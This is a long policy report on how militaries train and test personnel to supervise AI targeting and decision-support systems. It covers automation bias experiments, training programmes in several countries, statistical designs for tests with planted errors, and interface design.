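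Some evidence supports Cukor. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and had worked with its developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. They had the knowledge and authority to do this, and engineers nearby to help. Speed can also protect people without rushing a decision to kill. Brennan reports that AI cut the time to get threat warnings to American cockpits from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

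The critics are therefore right that human approval can become a formality, but speed alone does not cause this. It happens when commanders use all the time they save to approve more strikes. CSIS says Maven speeds up targeting without loss of rigour, but it does not provide the evidence about errors needed to support that claim.

An army could produce much of that evidence from its own records. For every recommendation, it could log how long the reviewer had the file open, whether she consulted anything outside the system, what she decided, and whether the target turned out to be what the software had indicated. If Cukor is right, difficult cases should now get more time, and reviewers should catch as large a share of errors on busy days as on quiet ones. If Mysyshyn is right, reviews will get shorter as the queue grows, and reviewers will approve more of the false targets that trainers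 add to it. The share of recommendations that reviewers reject would not show who is right, because a low figure could mean either that the software is excellent or that reviewers are inattentive.

The hardest part is finding out whether each target was correctly identified. Feldstein told the commission that the Pentagon should review its operations to see whether AI-assisted systems had identified the intended targets, and asked to what extent it was verifying the accuracy of thousands of strikes. Someone would also have to investigate a sample of rejected targets to find out how many were real.

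Casualty totals are weak evidence of an AI system's effect. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia after American forces began using it there in December 2017. But without a list of the strikes that involved Maven, a change in the number of deaths could equally result from looser rules or a more intense campaign.

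## How do states train people to supervise AI?

An analyst with ten minutes to check a target can still approve the wrong one if she doesn't know what to look for. The soldiers who told Probasco's team about an algorithm that performed worse in bad weather had engineers nearby to ask. Most people who supervise AI will have to learn about such weaknesses in training instead.

Much of the best advice on training people to supervise AI is about twenty years old and comes from US Army researchers who studied the Patriot shootdowns. The training that the United States announced in 2026 mostly teaches people to use AI tools, which is a different skill from supervising them, though some of it may help with supervision too.

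### Who needs to learn what?

Anyone with access to a chatbot needs basic AI literacy. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described a typical use in DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). Staff load their papers into the program and have it draft a report to Congress, which takes five hours instead of 200. They should know that the draft may contain invented facts, confidently worded, and that the five hours must include checking it against the papers. They also need to know what information to keep out of the program and whom to tell about a mistake. They don't need to know how a neural network works, so a short course is probably enough.

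Operators and analysts need to know their particular system well. In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) drew on earlier research to set out what these people must learn: how often the system is right, why it fails, and how the conditions of use affect its failures. Suppose software recognises 90% of vehicles correctly in summer but only 65% in snow, because its developers trained it on few snowy images. An analyst who knows this can rely on it more in summer and check the images more carefully herself when there is snow.

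She also needs separate figures for false flags and missed targets. If there are 100 rocket launchers in an area and the software flags 80 objects, of which 60 are launchers, a quarter of its flags are wrong. She can find those mistakes by checking each flag, but that won't help her find the 40 launchers the software missed.

Commanders and legal advisers seldom see the raw data, so they need to learn which questions to ask before they rely on an output. These include whether anyone has tested the software in this region and season, whether the supplier has changed it since, and whether two reports that agree come from the same phone records. Staff will sometimes have to answer "we don't know", and the commander must then decide whether to wait, accept the risk or refuse. That decision is harder than memorising the questions, and officers should practise it while someone presses them to decide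 quickly.

The specialists who test and buy systems have to find the failure patterns that analysts then learn. Hawley and his co-authors wanted developers and users to be "brutally honest" about reliability and to test a system until they found its limits. The specialists also need to write contracts that give the army access to test results and notice of updates.

In ExecutiveGov's *Army Intelligence's CAIO Talks Military AI Workforce Gaps*, Mario Roberts, the chief AI officer of US Army intelligence, says the Army's workforce does not yet have the skills to train, adjust and run AI models. He doubts that retraining builds expertise. He also admits that the Army recently deployed AI in a way that turned out not to suit the model.

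The Pentagon's 2020 AI education strategy grouped people by whether they lead, drive, create, facilitate, embed or employ AI. A clerk who drafts job descriptions and an analyst who approves targets would both seem to "employ" it, although only the analyst could get somebody killed by missing an error.

### Why drills fall short

Armies teach many jobs through drills. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) calls what drills build routine expertise, the ability to do a job reliably when things are as they appear. Adaptive expertise is the ability to notice when things are not as they appear and work out what to do.

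Drills suit a job such as setting up a Patriot launcher, because the steps come in a fixed order and an instructor can check each one. Deciding whether a symbol on a screen is really a missile doesn't follow fixed steps. Hawley and Mares think the Army was wrong to teach both jobs in much the same way.

Hawley and Mares start their explanation with the psychologist Gary Klein's research on how experienced people decide under pressure. Klein found that experts notice cues, recognise a pattern they have seen before, recall what they did about it, and briefly imagine how the same action would turn out now. They rarely list the options, score each one and pick the best, as commanders do in military textbooks. Deciding by recognition can take seconds, but it depends on having seen enough patterns.

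A crew that has practised only on missiles has one explanation for a fast track descending towards it, which is that the track is a missile, and the Tornado fitted that explanation. Practising on friendly jets coming in to land as well would at least have given a crew a second explanation to consider.

Hawley and Mares want to keep drills, because crews need routine expertise first. A soldier who has to think about which button to press has little attention left for doubting what the screen shows. But stopping at drills is dangerous, because people with only routine expertise may not realise that a situation has changed and that they need to start thinking.

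Adaptive expertise also takes a long time to develop. Hawley and Mares cite an estimate by Donald Norman, another psychologist, that a complex skill takes at least 5,000 hours of practice with feedback, or about two years of full-time work. They describe a US Patriot battalion that expected soldiers to reach the entry-level crew standard within 180 days of arrival and the most advanced standard within 270. At forty hours a week, 270 days allow about 1,540 hours, in addition to what the soldiers learned at school. People in the Patriot community often told the researchers that the entry-level certificate was really a learner's permit.

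| Job, as of 2006 | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot control officer | About 8 months |
| US enlisted Patriot control assistant | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot control officer | At least 31 months |
| US air traffic controller for en route flights | 28 to 40 months |

The Israeli total includes time in a unit and general officer training, so the gap in actual Patriot practice was smaller than it appears in the table. Hawley and colleagues did not claim that Israel's training was the right length. They also reported that Israeli operators took regular practical exams and automatically came off alert duty if they failed.

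It is unclear how much of this applies to an analyst who works with modern AI, partly because her software may change before she masters it. In the Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to arrange for the latest AI models to reach the force within 30 days of their public release (Department of War, 2026). An analyst who has spent a year learning where one model fails can't assume that its successor fails in the same places. Her knowledge of the enemy and her habit of checking will stay useful for longer.

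### How can people practise catching errors?

After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board recommended training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". For example, an instructor might spend four days teaching analysts in a targeting cell to confirm rocket launchers by their shape, heat and tyre tracks. On the fifth day, without warning them, the instructor could have the software flag a crane lorry on a building site, which passes two of the three checks, and miss a real launcher under a bridge. One analyst might ask for another drone pass, and another might call a patrol that drove by that morning. Both could be right, so the instructor has to judge their reasoning as well as the result, which is harder than checking that they followed set steps.

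Hawley and Mares estimate that a training scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same group, because trainees recognise it and start trying to win the exercise. Hawley and colleagues also cite a warning from the engineer Jens Rasmussen that an abnormal event becomes routine once it enters the training programme. If an army only adds "friendly jet mistaken for a missile" to its drills, it prepares crews for an accident that has already happened. Instructors also have to use the case to discuss what should have made the crew stop and think, so that trainees can recognise a different problem.

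Analysts also need to see their own software fail. An instructor could give them 200 archived images that the software has already labelled, 20 of them wrongly, and ask which labels they would trust. After each image, the instructor would tell them whether the label was right and, if it was wrong, what had caused the error, such as snow or camouflage netting.

If the software is normally wrong 1% of the time, analysts would have to review about 2,000 ordinary images to see 20 errors. At ten minutes each, that would take more than 330 hours, compared with about 33 hours for 200 images with errors added. But adding errors may lead trainees to expect one in every ten images, so the instructor should tell them the real rate and finish with a batch that reflects it.

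Research cited by Hawley and colleagues found that people can manage imperfect automation if they are warned beforehand how and why it fails. It also found that an aid that was right less than 75% of the time was worse than no aid. The students in Skitka's study were told that their computer could be wrong, but not when. Hawley and colleagues were still not sure that well-prepared operators could always tell when to trust a system.

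Crews can practise questioning a system's classification in a timed game. The screen labels a track as an incoming missile, and the trainee may ask the instructor three questions before she has to decide. "Is it fast?" doesn't help much, because jets are fast too. "Is it on the route our aircraft use to come home?" is a better question because it helps her tell a jet from a missile. "Can the next battery see it?" might expose a false track caused by interference. An intelligence analyst could play the same game with a name on a target list, asking what innocent explanation would produce the same score.

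Trainees should ask these questions aloud. Michael Hay, a US Army psychologist writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, describes NASA experiments in which flight crews given automated cues talked less before deciding than crews with paper checklists, and made more mistakes when the cues were wrong. Hawley and Mares suggest borrowing aviation's crew resource management, which teaches crews to share information, coordinate their work and back each other up. An instructor could add a rule that, if there is time, a second crew member must offer another explanation before anybody fires.

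Analysts can also train with the tool switched off. Klein worried that software that filters information can stop newcomers from ever seeing the cues that experts use. A targeting cell could search an hour of drone footage by eye in the morning and another hour with the software in the afternoon, then compare what it missed each time. The analysts would find out what they could still do if jamming cut off the tool, and they would have their own results to compare with the software's.

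Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, want officers to learn staff planning both with and without AI (*Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*). Hay compares this to practising with a map and compass in case satellite navigation fails. An army has too little time to keep every old skill, and Reid (2026), in *What Must a Soldier Still Know?*, considers which to keep.

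Hegseth's strategy gives American commanders a reason to avoid practising without AI. Officials will review the funding of exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate AI and autonomous capabilities". A commander could meet this requirement by using AI on the first day of an exercise and switching it off on the second, but one worried about his budget may prefer to leave it on.

Simulators let instructors run many of these exercises without risking lives. An air-defence instructor might replay a recorded morning of air traffic, make one friendly aircraft's transponder stop answering, and pause after the crew's decision to review what each person saw. Hawley and Mares point out that the simulator is not training in itself. Somebody has to work out which decisions trainees need to practise, write events that force those decisions, set a standard and explain why each answer was right or wrong.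 That takes a lot of staff. The American academy for air traffic controllers had about two instructors for each student, one to coach and one to check skills.

Simulations can include only known faults. Simulated images may also differ from real ones in ways that affect a recognition program but not a human eye, so trainees could learn failure patterns that exist only in the simulator. Fear and exhaustion are also hard to reproduce. Hay therefore wants the Army to study soldiers using AI at its combat training centres, where it could measure whether sleep-deprived units make more AI-related errors than rested ones.

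Staff officers need to practise on plans that are nearly right. For example, a language model might write a sensible plan for a brigade to cross a river, except that it sends tanks over a bridge too weak to carry them because the model used an old survey. One instructor plays a commander who wants to issue orders within the hour. Another watches who finds the mistake and whether a captain who finds it can get the colonel to listen. A week later, the same staff should receive a sound plan, or they will learn to reject whatever the model produces.

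Ringquist and Thompson would presumably want the staff to debate the sound plan too. They worry about "moral deskilling", in which officers who routinely defer to AI lose the practical judgement that comes from deliberating. They think this can happen even when the advice is good.

### What does the United States teach?

All first-year cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point must take AI105, an introduction to computing, cyberspace and AI. About 1,200 take it each year, according to the West Point Association of Graduates' *Spring Newsletter 2026* (2026). The newsletter links the requirement to the class of 2027, but West Point's *Advancing Military Leadership in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* says it begins with the class of 2029.

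Cadets build on this in CY305, a core course where they do projects with generative AI. Those not majoring in engineering can also take three courses on programming, preparing data and building AI models, and the academy offers a minor in AI. West Point lists critical thinking, ethics and security among the subjects of AI105, and describes CY305 mainly in terms of creativity, productivity and confidence. It doesn't mention practice in catching a system's errors, although instructors may include some. Graduates should understand AI better than most officers, but they will still have to learn the weaknesses of whatever system their unit uses.

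The biggest effort to train people already in service is for GenAI.mil, a platform that has offered commercial chatbots to the department's roughly three million staff since December 2025. Hegseth told all of them to start using it immediately and to treat AI as a "teammate", according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Employees can take free live or on-demand training on each chatbot.

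By June 2026, according to Michael, 1.5 million people were using the platform and 50,000 had signed up for training, with more on a waiting list. That is one sign-up for every 30 users. This ratio probably understates how many people have learned something, since others may use the on-demand lessons or attend local events. A workshop at Tinker Air Force Base drew more people than the room could hold, according to the title of the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd*. Still, the department told everybody to use the tools before it had enough training places for those who asked.

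The January strategy does little to correct this. Hegseth gave each part of the department 60 days to submit plans for hiring and developing people with AI skills, but he set no standard for supervising AI outputs. He also told officials to eliminate "blockers" in several areas, including testing and certification. Some may be pointless paperwork, but if officials end up doing less testing, instructors will know less about where a system fails.

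According to the Department of the Air Force's *DAF launches plan to bolster AI workforce*, the Air Force has since approved a plan to teach everyone basic AI literacy and to assess people in AI-related jobs on demonstrated skill instead of completed courses. The change, which is so far only planned, is sensible because Hawley and Mares had seen Patriot soldiers complete their training events without meeting the performance goals. The U.S. Navy has also announced a strategy to train and qualify people for work with AI. In *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields*, Stassis (2026) reports that the research organisation RAND has proposed short certificates that Air Force personnel could collect over a career.

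Under a US law enacted on 18 December 2025, the Pentagon has a year to add AI to its compulsory cybersecurity course for soldiers and civilian employees, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025). The new material must cover the "unique cybersecurity challenges" of AI, as quoted by CyberScoop. This may teach people to protect data and recognise attacks on an AI system, but the law does not require them to learn how to tell whether an ordinary output is correct.

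### Britain, NATO and China

Comparable figures for the United Kingdom are hard to find. Its recent announcements concern equipment, data and partnerships. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, report that the government has allocated more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030. In August 2026, Britain gained access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train its AI systems on battlefield data. British analysts will still need to learn where these systems go wrong.

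Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more openness about how Britain uses military AI. Both would help instructors, who can only teach failure patterns somebody has found and disclosed. Testing and openness matter more because Britain relies on American technology, and its specialists may have to find the weaknesses of systems they did not build.

NATO differs because its members train most of their own forces, so officers from several countries may read the same screen in a NATO headquarters after quite different preparation. Members aim to spend 3.5% of national income on core defence by 2035, but that target does not require them to teach analysts when to doubt their software. Published figures on the hours taught or people trained in an alliance-wide course on supervising AI are as hard to find as the British ones.

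Since 2022, China's National University of Defense Technology has taught a course called "Artificial Intelligence Theory and Practice" to engineering postgraduates who do not specialize in AI. In *Trung Quốc dạy cách đưa AI vào kịch bản tác chiến*, the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong reports that researchers at the university proposed redesigning the course in July 2026 because the existing lessons were too remote from combat.

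The proposed course would be built entirely around a battle fought with unmanned systems, from finding a target to assessing the damage. In one exercise, students would train a team of simulated drones to surround a valuable target. In others, they would use reasoning under uncertainty to diagnose a faulty vehicle or assess a warning of a border intrusion. The university has already built an online simulator in which students design a map, assign forces and let AI programs fight each other.

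The proposed course would also cover skewed data, sensitivity to the surroundings, cyberattacks, and the legal and ethical limits of autonomous weapons. The researchers say that AI should only assist and that people must keep command. Students who have trained a drone team may understand better than most users why it fails in unfamiliar terrain. But the course is for engineering students, and Tiền Phong gives no hours or student numbers for it, and no evidence about how China prepares the officers who will approve AI recommendations in a war.

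| Programme | Who takes it | Compulsory? | Published numbers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Point's AI105 | First-year cadets | Yes | About 1,200 a year | Delivered |
| GenAI.mil training | Pentagon staff | Offered free | 50,000 sign-ups by June | Under way, with a waiting list in June |
| AI in US cybersecurity training | US forces and civilian employees | Yes | None | Due by 18 December 2026 |
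| US Air Force literacy plan | All personnel | Not stated | None | Announced |
| Chinese university's AI course | Engineering postgraduates outside AI | Not stated | None | Delivered since 2022 |
| Redesign of the Chinese course | The same students | Not stated | None | Proposed |

The published descriptions don't give the hours of practice in any of these programmes or the number of people who have practised catching errors in a system they supervise.

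### Does general AI literacy help?

Critics have reason to suspect that general AI literacy courses mainly lead people to use AI more. The Department of War says its GenAI.mil sessions are "designed to build confidence in using AI". In a later announcement, it promised training that would help staff "learn the platform" and bring AI into their daily work. Hegseth's strategy makes usage one of the measures of success. Michael compared the rules for chatbots with those for a web browser, which suggests he was thinking more about forbidden uses than wrong answers.

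Greater confidence in AI helps people who reject its good advice, but it is a problem for those who already accept too much. Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country experiment offers weak evidence that a little knowledge of AI makes people switch to its answer more often. Skitka's findings are a more serious problem for short courses. Warning the students did little to protect them, so telling people that AI is fallible may not change much.

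Ringquist and Thompson, who support AI literacy training, think it should cover when to rely mainly on human judgement, and that training with AI must include training against overreliance. Horowitz told Defense One that the results from West Point suggest training against automation bias could work. The cadets there were more excited about AI than the public, but also about twice as likely to worry about its dangers.

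There is also a case for learning through use. Roberts argues that the Army won't learn without deploying AI, even if it makes mistakes. Augier and Porchia, in *AI in Military Education*, warn that students who let a chatbot think for them may learn less, but they believe teachers can reduce this risk by using AI in class. A teacher could ask students to find the errors in a chatbot's account of a battle they have already studied, which would teach them more about the chatbot's limits than a lecture on prompts.

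Both sides are partly right because "literacy" covers very different lessons. A good short course can get a clerk to check a quotation or a commander to ask for an error rate, but it can't teach an analyst that her software confuses cranes with launchers or give her practice in rejecting its results. General literacy is worth teaching to everybody, but an army should not treat it as training for approving targets.

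The Air Force's plan would require people in "AI-aligned" roles to prove their skill, but it leaves open whether those roles include people who review AI recommendations. The term clearly fits a data scientist. An intelligence officer who reviews recommendations all day needs to show her skill at least as much, but she may need only the basic course if the Air Force doesn't classify her job as an AI role.

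## How can a state tell whether the training has worked?

An intelligence officer can prove her skill most directly by catching her own system's mistakes in a test where the examiners know which outputs are wrong. Psychologists have run experiments like this for decades, and some of these studies compared people with different training.

### Practice with a failing system

In several experiments at the Berlin Institute of Technology, students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When a fault occurred, a program raised an alarm and diagnosed the cause. Students could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and graphs, but each reading disappeared after ten seconds and they had other tasks to do at the same time.

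Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) exposed some of their 24 participants to rare mistakes by the program during training. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that people who had never experienced a mistake were more inclined to accept a diagnosis without checking it properly. Even so, 21% of all the participants later followed a wrong diagnosis.

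In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) gave 88 engineering students a wrong diagnosis at the end of a session. Half had also received one at the start. Nine of the 44 students who had seen no earlier mistake followed the final wrong diagnosis (20.4%), compared with two of the 44 who had seen one (4.5%).

Training may only help people catch the kinds of failure they have experienced. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained one group of students with a program that twice failed to raise an alarm, and only warned the other group that failures could happen. When the program missed a fault during the test, 80% of the students who had only been warned missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had practised with missed alarms. Each group had only about ten people, but the gap is large.

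Later in the test, the program raised an alarm but diagnosed the wrong cause. This time practice made no difference, and 74% of all the students ordered the wrong repair. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, students who had seen wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more carefully but did not watch more closely for missing alarms. An army that trains analysts on its software's false flags therefore shouldn't assume that they will also notice the launchers the software overlooks.

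Explaining the problem can also help. In the follow-up experiment with 144 students, Skitka compared three kinds of instruction:

| What the students heard | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check the computer | 3.84 (64%) |
| They must check the computer | 3.31 (55%) |
| They must check it, with an explanation of the errors people make with automation | 2.59 (43%) |

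Only the explanation produced a detectable improvement, and it did not reduce the number of unannounced events that students missed. Showing the word "Verify" beside each instruction had no effect on either kind of error.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. These results are consistent with that, since students who had heard the explanation still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. But training that cuts errors by a third is worth having, even if many errors remain.

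### Making people answer for accuracy

Another approach is to tell people that they will have to account for their performance. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, reports that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found this reduced both omission and commission errors. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among those whom the researchers held accountable.

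*Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that imposing accountability had no significant effect on professional pilots in simulated flights. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of whether the researchers had imposed accountability, checked more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people. Perhaps pilots already expect to answer for a crash, so a researcher adds little by telling them they are accountable.

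How well people check an AI system also depends on what they have to answer for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. An analyst who must justify every rejection but no approvals also faces extra work when she rejects a suggestion. A commander who wants accuracy should hold her to account for both.

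None of these experiments trained soldiers or officers to supervise a machine. The West Point study by Kahn and colleagues had military participants but did not assign anyone to training. Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1997) improved army commanders' assessments of battlefield situations by coaching them to explain their reasoning and consider other explanations. That result is encouraging, but understanding a battle is different from catching a machine's mistakes.

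The results also vary too much for an army to rely on a figure from them, so it has to test its own people on its own system. In two Berlin experiments with nearly the same task, 21% of people followed a wrong diagnosis in one and about 75% did in the other.

### Certificates, confidence and clicks

Passing a test of doing a job by hand does not show that someone can supervise a program that does it. Completing a course shows even less, though completions are the easiest thing to count. In a study by Reichenbach and colleagues, all the students practised for about four hours and then passed a test of finding faults without the help of a diagnostic program. The researchers also told them always to check the program's diagnoses. When it later gave a wrong diagnosis, a fifth of the students who had not seen it fail before still followed it.

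Asking people how well they are doing is also unreliable. In Skitka's first simulator experiment, students who believed that the computer made them more accurate tended to make more errors of both kinds. Wilkins told half of his 40 participants that he would interview them after a computer simulation. This changed how they played, but a questionnaire alone would have missed the change because they did not rate themselves as significantly more prepared to justify their decisions.

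Computer logs can also mislead, though they seem more objective. In an experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 11 of the 18 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to recognise the error. They seem to have looked at the readings without taking them in. Students who caught the mistake spent longer on readings that did not fit the diagnosis. A log can therefore show that an analyst opened drone footage, but not that she noticed a school bus in it.

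### A test with planted errors

A better test measures whether people catch mistakes. Examiners could start with several hundred old outputs that somebody has since checked against independent evidence. They would leave most unchanged, replace a correct label with a wrong one in some, and remove the flag from a real target in others, so that analysts had to find it themselves. The analysts would work through the whole set at their normal pace, with the same paperwork for rejecting an output as they have on duty.

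The examiners should record the share of planted errors that the analysts catch, separately for false flags and missing flags. They should also record the share of correct outputs that the analysts overturn, because analysts could catch every false flag by rejecting everything. When the software is usually right, overturning even a small share of its correct outputs can cancel the benefit of catching its errors.

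Finally, the examiners should record how long the crew takes on each case, since a crew that does well with an hour per case may do badly with ten minutes. They should run the test on archived data or in an exercise, because a false target planted in a live system could cause a weapon to fire, as a false track did with a Patriot launcher in 2003.

### How many errors are enough?

Suppose an army wants to show that a crew misses fewer than 5% of planted errors. A crew that misses exactly 5% has a 0.95 chance of catching each one, so its chance of catching 59 in a row is:

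0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

A crew with a 5% miss rate would have just under a 5% chance of making 59 catches in a row, and a worse crew would have an even smaller chance. If a crew makes all 59, the army can therefore say with 95% confidence that the crew's miss rate is below 5%. Fifty-eight catches would not quite be enough, because the chance would be 5.1%.

If the army allows one miss, it has to add the chance of catching everything to the chance of missing exactly one. The total first falls below 5% with 93 planted errors:

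0.95⁹³ + 93 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹² ≈ 0.04997

The same calculation gives the number of planted errors for other standards:

| To show a miss rate below | With no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The army must choose the number of trials and permitted misses before the test begins. Suppose examiners plan for 59 errors, see one miss and continue to 93. A crew with a true miss rate of 5% now has two chances to pass and will pass about 7.5% of the time.

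A good crew can also fail. One that misses only 2% of errors has a 30% chance of catching 59 in a row, and a 44% chance of passing the longer test with one miss allowed. Failing is a reason to look at what the crew missed, but it doesn't prove its miss rate is above 5%.

These tests take a lot of work. If one output in 20 is wrong, a test with 59 errors needs 1,180 outputs, which would take about 197 hours to review at ten minutes each. Ten analysts could split the work at about 20 hours each, but each would see only about six errors. An analyst who misses one error in five would still catch all six about a quarter of the time, so the result measures the crew as a whole and is only weak evidence about any one member.

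A pass also doesn't prove that the training worked, because the crew may have been good enough to pass already. To find out, an army could train a randomly chosen half of its analysts in spring, test everybody in summer, and train the rest in autumn. If training raises the share of errors caught from 60% to 80%, the army would need about 80 planted errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

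### What weakens the test?

People who know they are taking a test look harder for mistakes. Even those who don't know may become more careful after the first planted error they notice. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, 80% of the students who had only been warned missed the first fault that came without an alarm, but 22% missed the next one. An average of the two figures would have hidden how badly they did when the fault surprised them. Examiners should report each person's result on the first planted error separately, and spread the other errors over weeks of ordinary exercises.

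The planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. An instructor who pastes a rocket launcher into a photograph may leave a shadow pointing the wrong way. Real mistakes from the software's records make a better test, but those records contain only the mistakes that somebody noticed. If examiners use nothing else, they will overestimate how many errors their analysts catch. They can find some of the unnoticed mistakes by reinvestigating a random sample of the outputs that analysts approved, using new evidence.

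The calculations above also assume that the trials are independent, which is rarely true when one person faces several errors. A tired analyst may miss three errors in a row. If every planted error is a crane labelled as a launcher, an analyst who learns to recognise cranes will catch them all. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) makes recommendations for experiments in which people use the same algorithm repeatedly.

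Statisticians have a common correction for this, which is to divide the number of trials by:

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

*m* is the number of trials per person, and *ρ* measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's results) to 1 (identical). If ten analysts face six errors each and *ρ* is 0.2, the divisor is 2. Their 60 trials are worth about 30 independent ones, so if the analysts caught every error, that would show a miss rate below 10%, but not below 5%. Using more analysts with fewer errors each, or a wider variety of errors, would reduce the problem.

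### Skill loss and retesting

A good test result shows only what a person could do on the day of the test. Manzey and colleagues had students manage faults by hand, then with a program, then by hand again. Students whose program had carried out the repairs did not get better at stabilising the system by hand, while students who had kept making the repairs themselves did. All the groups continued to improve at diagnosing faults, perhaps because they still had to check the program's diagnoses. An army should therefore retest its staff, with the software switched off, on the tasks that the software has taken over.

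There is little evidence on how long the benefits of training last. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, students who had seen an early mistake were still checking more thoroughly two hours later, looking at 97.4% of the necessary readings on average, compared with 92.0% for the others. But the experiment ended that day, so it doesn't show what those students would have done after six months of correct diagnoses. Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last either.

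A software update can also make a test result out of date, because the new version may make different mistakes. Examiners need to collect examples of those mistakes and test analysts on them.

That is difficult if new models arrive within 30 days of their public release, as Hegseth has ordered. Few units could spare 197 hours of analysts' time every month. A test with 20 planted errors would be more practical, but even a perfect score would only rule out miss rates above about 14%. An army could use the short test after small updates, and the full test when the model changes or a crew does badly on the short one.

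To decide how often to retest, a state could measure how quickly skill fades by testing randomly chosen groups one, three and six months after the same course. If the share of errors caught has dropped sharply by the third month, a year is too long for a certificate to remain valid. Failing a test must also have consequences, but a commander can take failing analysts off duty, as Israel did with its Patriot operators, only if qualified replacements are available.

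## What can system design and organisation do that training cannot?

Even a well-trained person cannot notice a fault that their equipment does not show. The Tornado that an American Patriot battery shot down in 2003 had a broken transponder, and the cockpit gave no sign of it. Training could not have alerted the two airmen that their aircraft was failing to identify itself, but a warning light might have.

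Kahn and colleagues sort the causes of automation bias into three levels. At the user level, the causes include what a person knows about a system and how much they trust it. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, admitted in an email that he had driven past his exits while testing the company's driver-assistance system because he was busy with emails and calls. The second level is technical design. When ice disrupted the speed readings on Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot switched off and the crew stalled the aircraft. So many alerts appeared at once that it was very hard to work out what was happening.

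The third level is the organisation, with its rules, incentives and habits. Faulty accounting software at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. Despite substantial evidence of errors, people found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters had committed theft than that the software was faulty.

The levels overlap. Boeing added software to its 737 Max that pilots could override, but it explained the change poorly, and pilots did not react as its engineers had assumed. Two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Better training would probably have helped, but experience offers only partial protection. In a study described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists got 82% right when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong.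 For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

### Asking for the person's judgement first

An interface can require an analyst to mark an image "launcher" or "no launcher" before it shows her the software's answer. This is meant to prevent anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees pulls their own towards it. Telling people to resist anchoring doesn't reliably work. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, cite an experiment in which people took an AI's answers into account even after the researchers had told them to ignore those answers.

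Many experiments, including Horowitz and Kahn's, follow this order, which *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes as a standard way to measure how much advice changes people's judgements. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When the AI contradicted people's own judgement, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong. Committing to an answer first may therefore make people less likely to accept the AI's correct answers as well as its wrong ones.

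Kokje and colleagues tested other ways of delaying advice. Eighty people decided whether two photographs showed the same man, much as a border officer does with a passport. The AI was right in 92.5% of cases. In one condition its answer appeared alongside the photographs. In the other, participants had to press a key to see it, which they did 27% of the time. Overall accuracy was about the same in both. However, the AI was wrong about only six of the 80 pairs that each person judged in each condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. In another experiment, participants saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted their own. They followed it less often, but their overall accuracy did not change detectably.

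Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's recommendation therefore makes most sense when following a wrong recommendation is worse than ignoring a correct one. This is usually the case when they are deciding whether to add a name to a target list, but often not when they are responding to a warning of an incoming missile.

### Confidence scores and explanations

*Show me the evidence* (2026) separates measures that make people weigh the evidence for themselves from those that tell them how reliable the system is. A confidence score, such as "launcher, 91%", is of the second kind. In principle it lets an analyst focus on the doubtful cases, and *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on housing estimates in which such scores helped people calibrate their trust.

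But a percentage can look more informative than it is. Kokje and colleagues used a face-matching program that calculates a "distance" between two faces, and they converted a distance of 0.75 into a similarity rating of 25%. This does not mean there is a 25% chance that the photographs show the same man. They also review three earlier studies in which similarity ratings failed to reduce people's reliance on wrong answers. In one, participants followed the AI more when the researchers had told them it was highly accurate, although its accuracy had not changed. A supplier's optimistic accuracy figure could affect an analyst in the same way.

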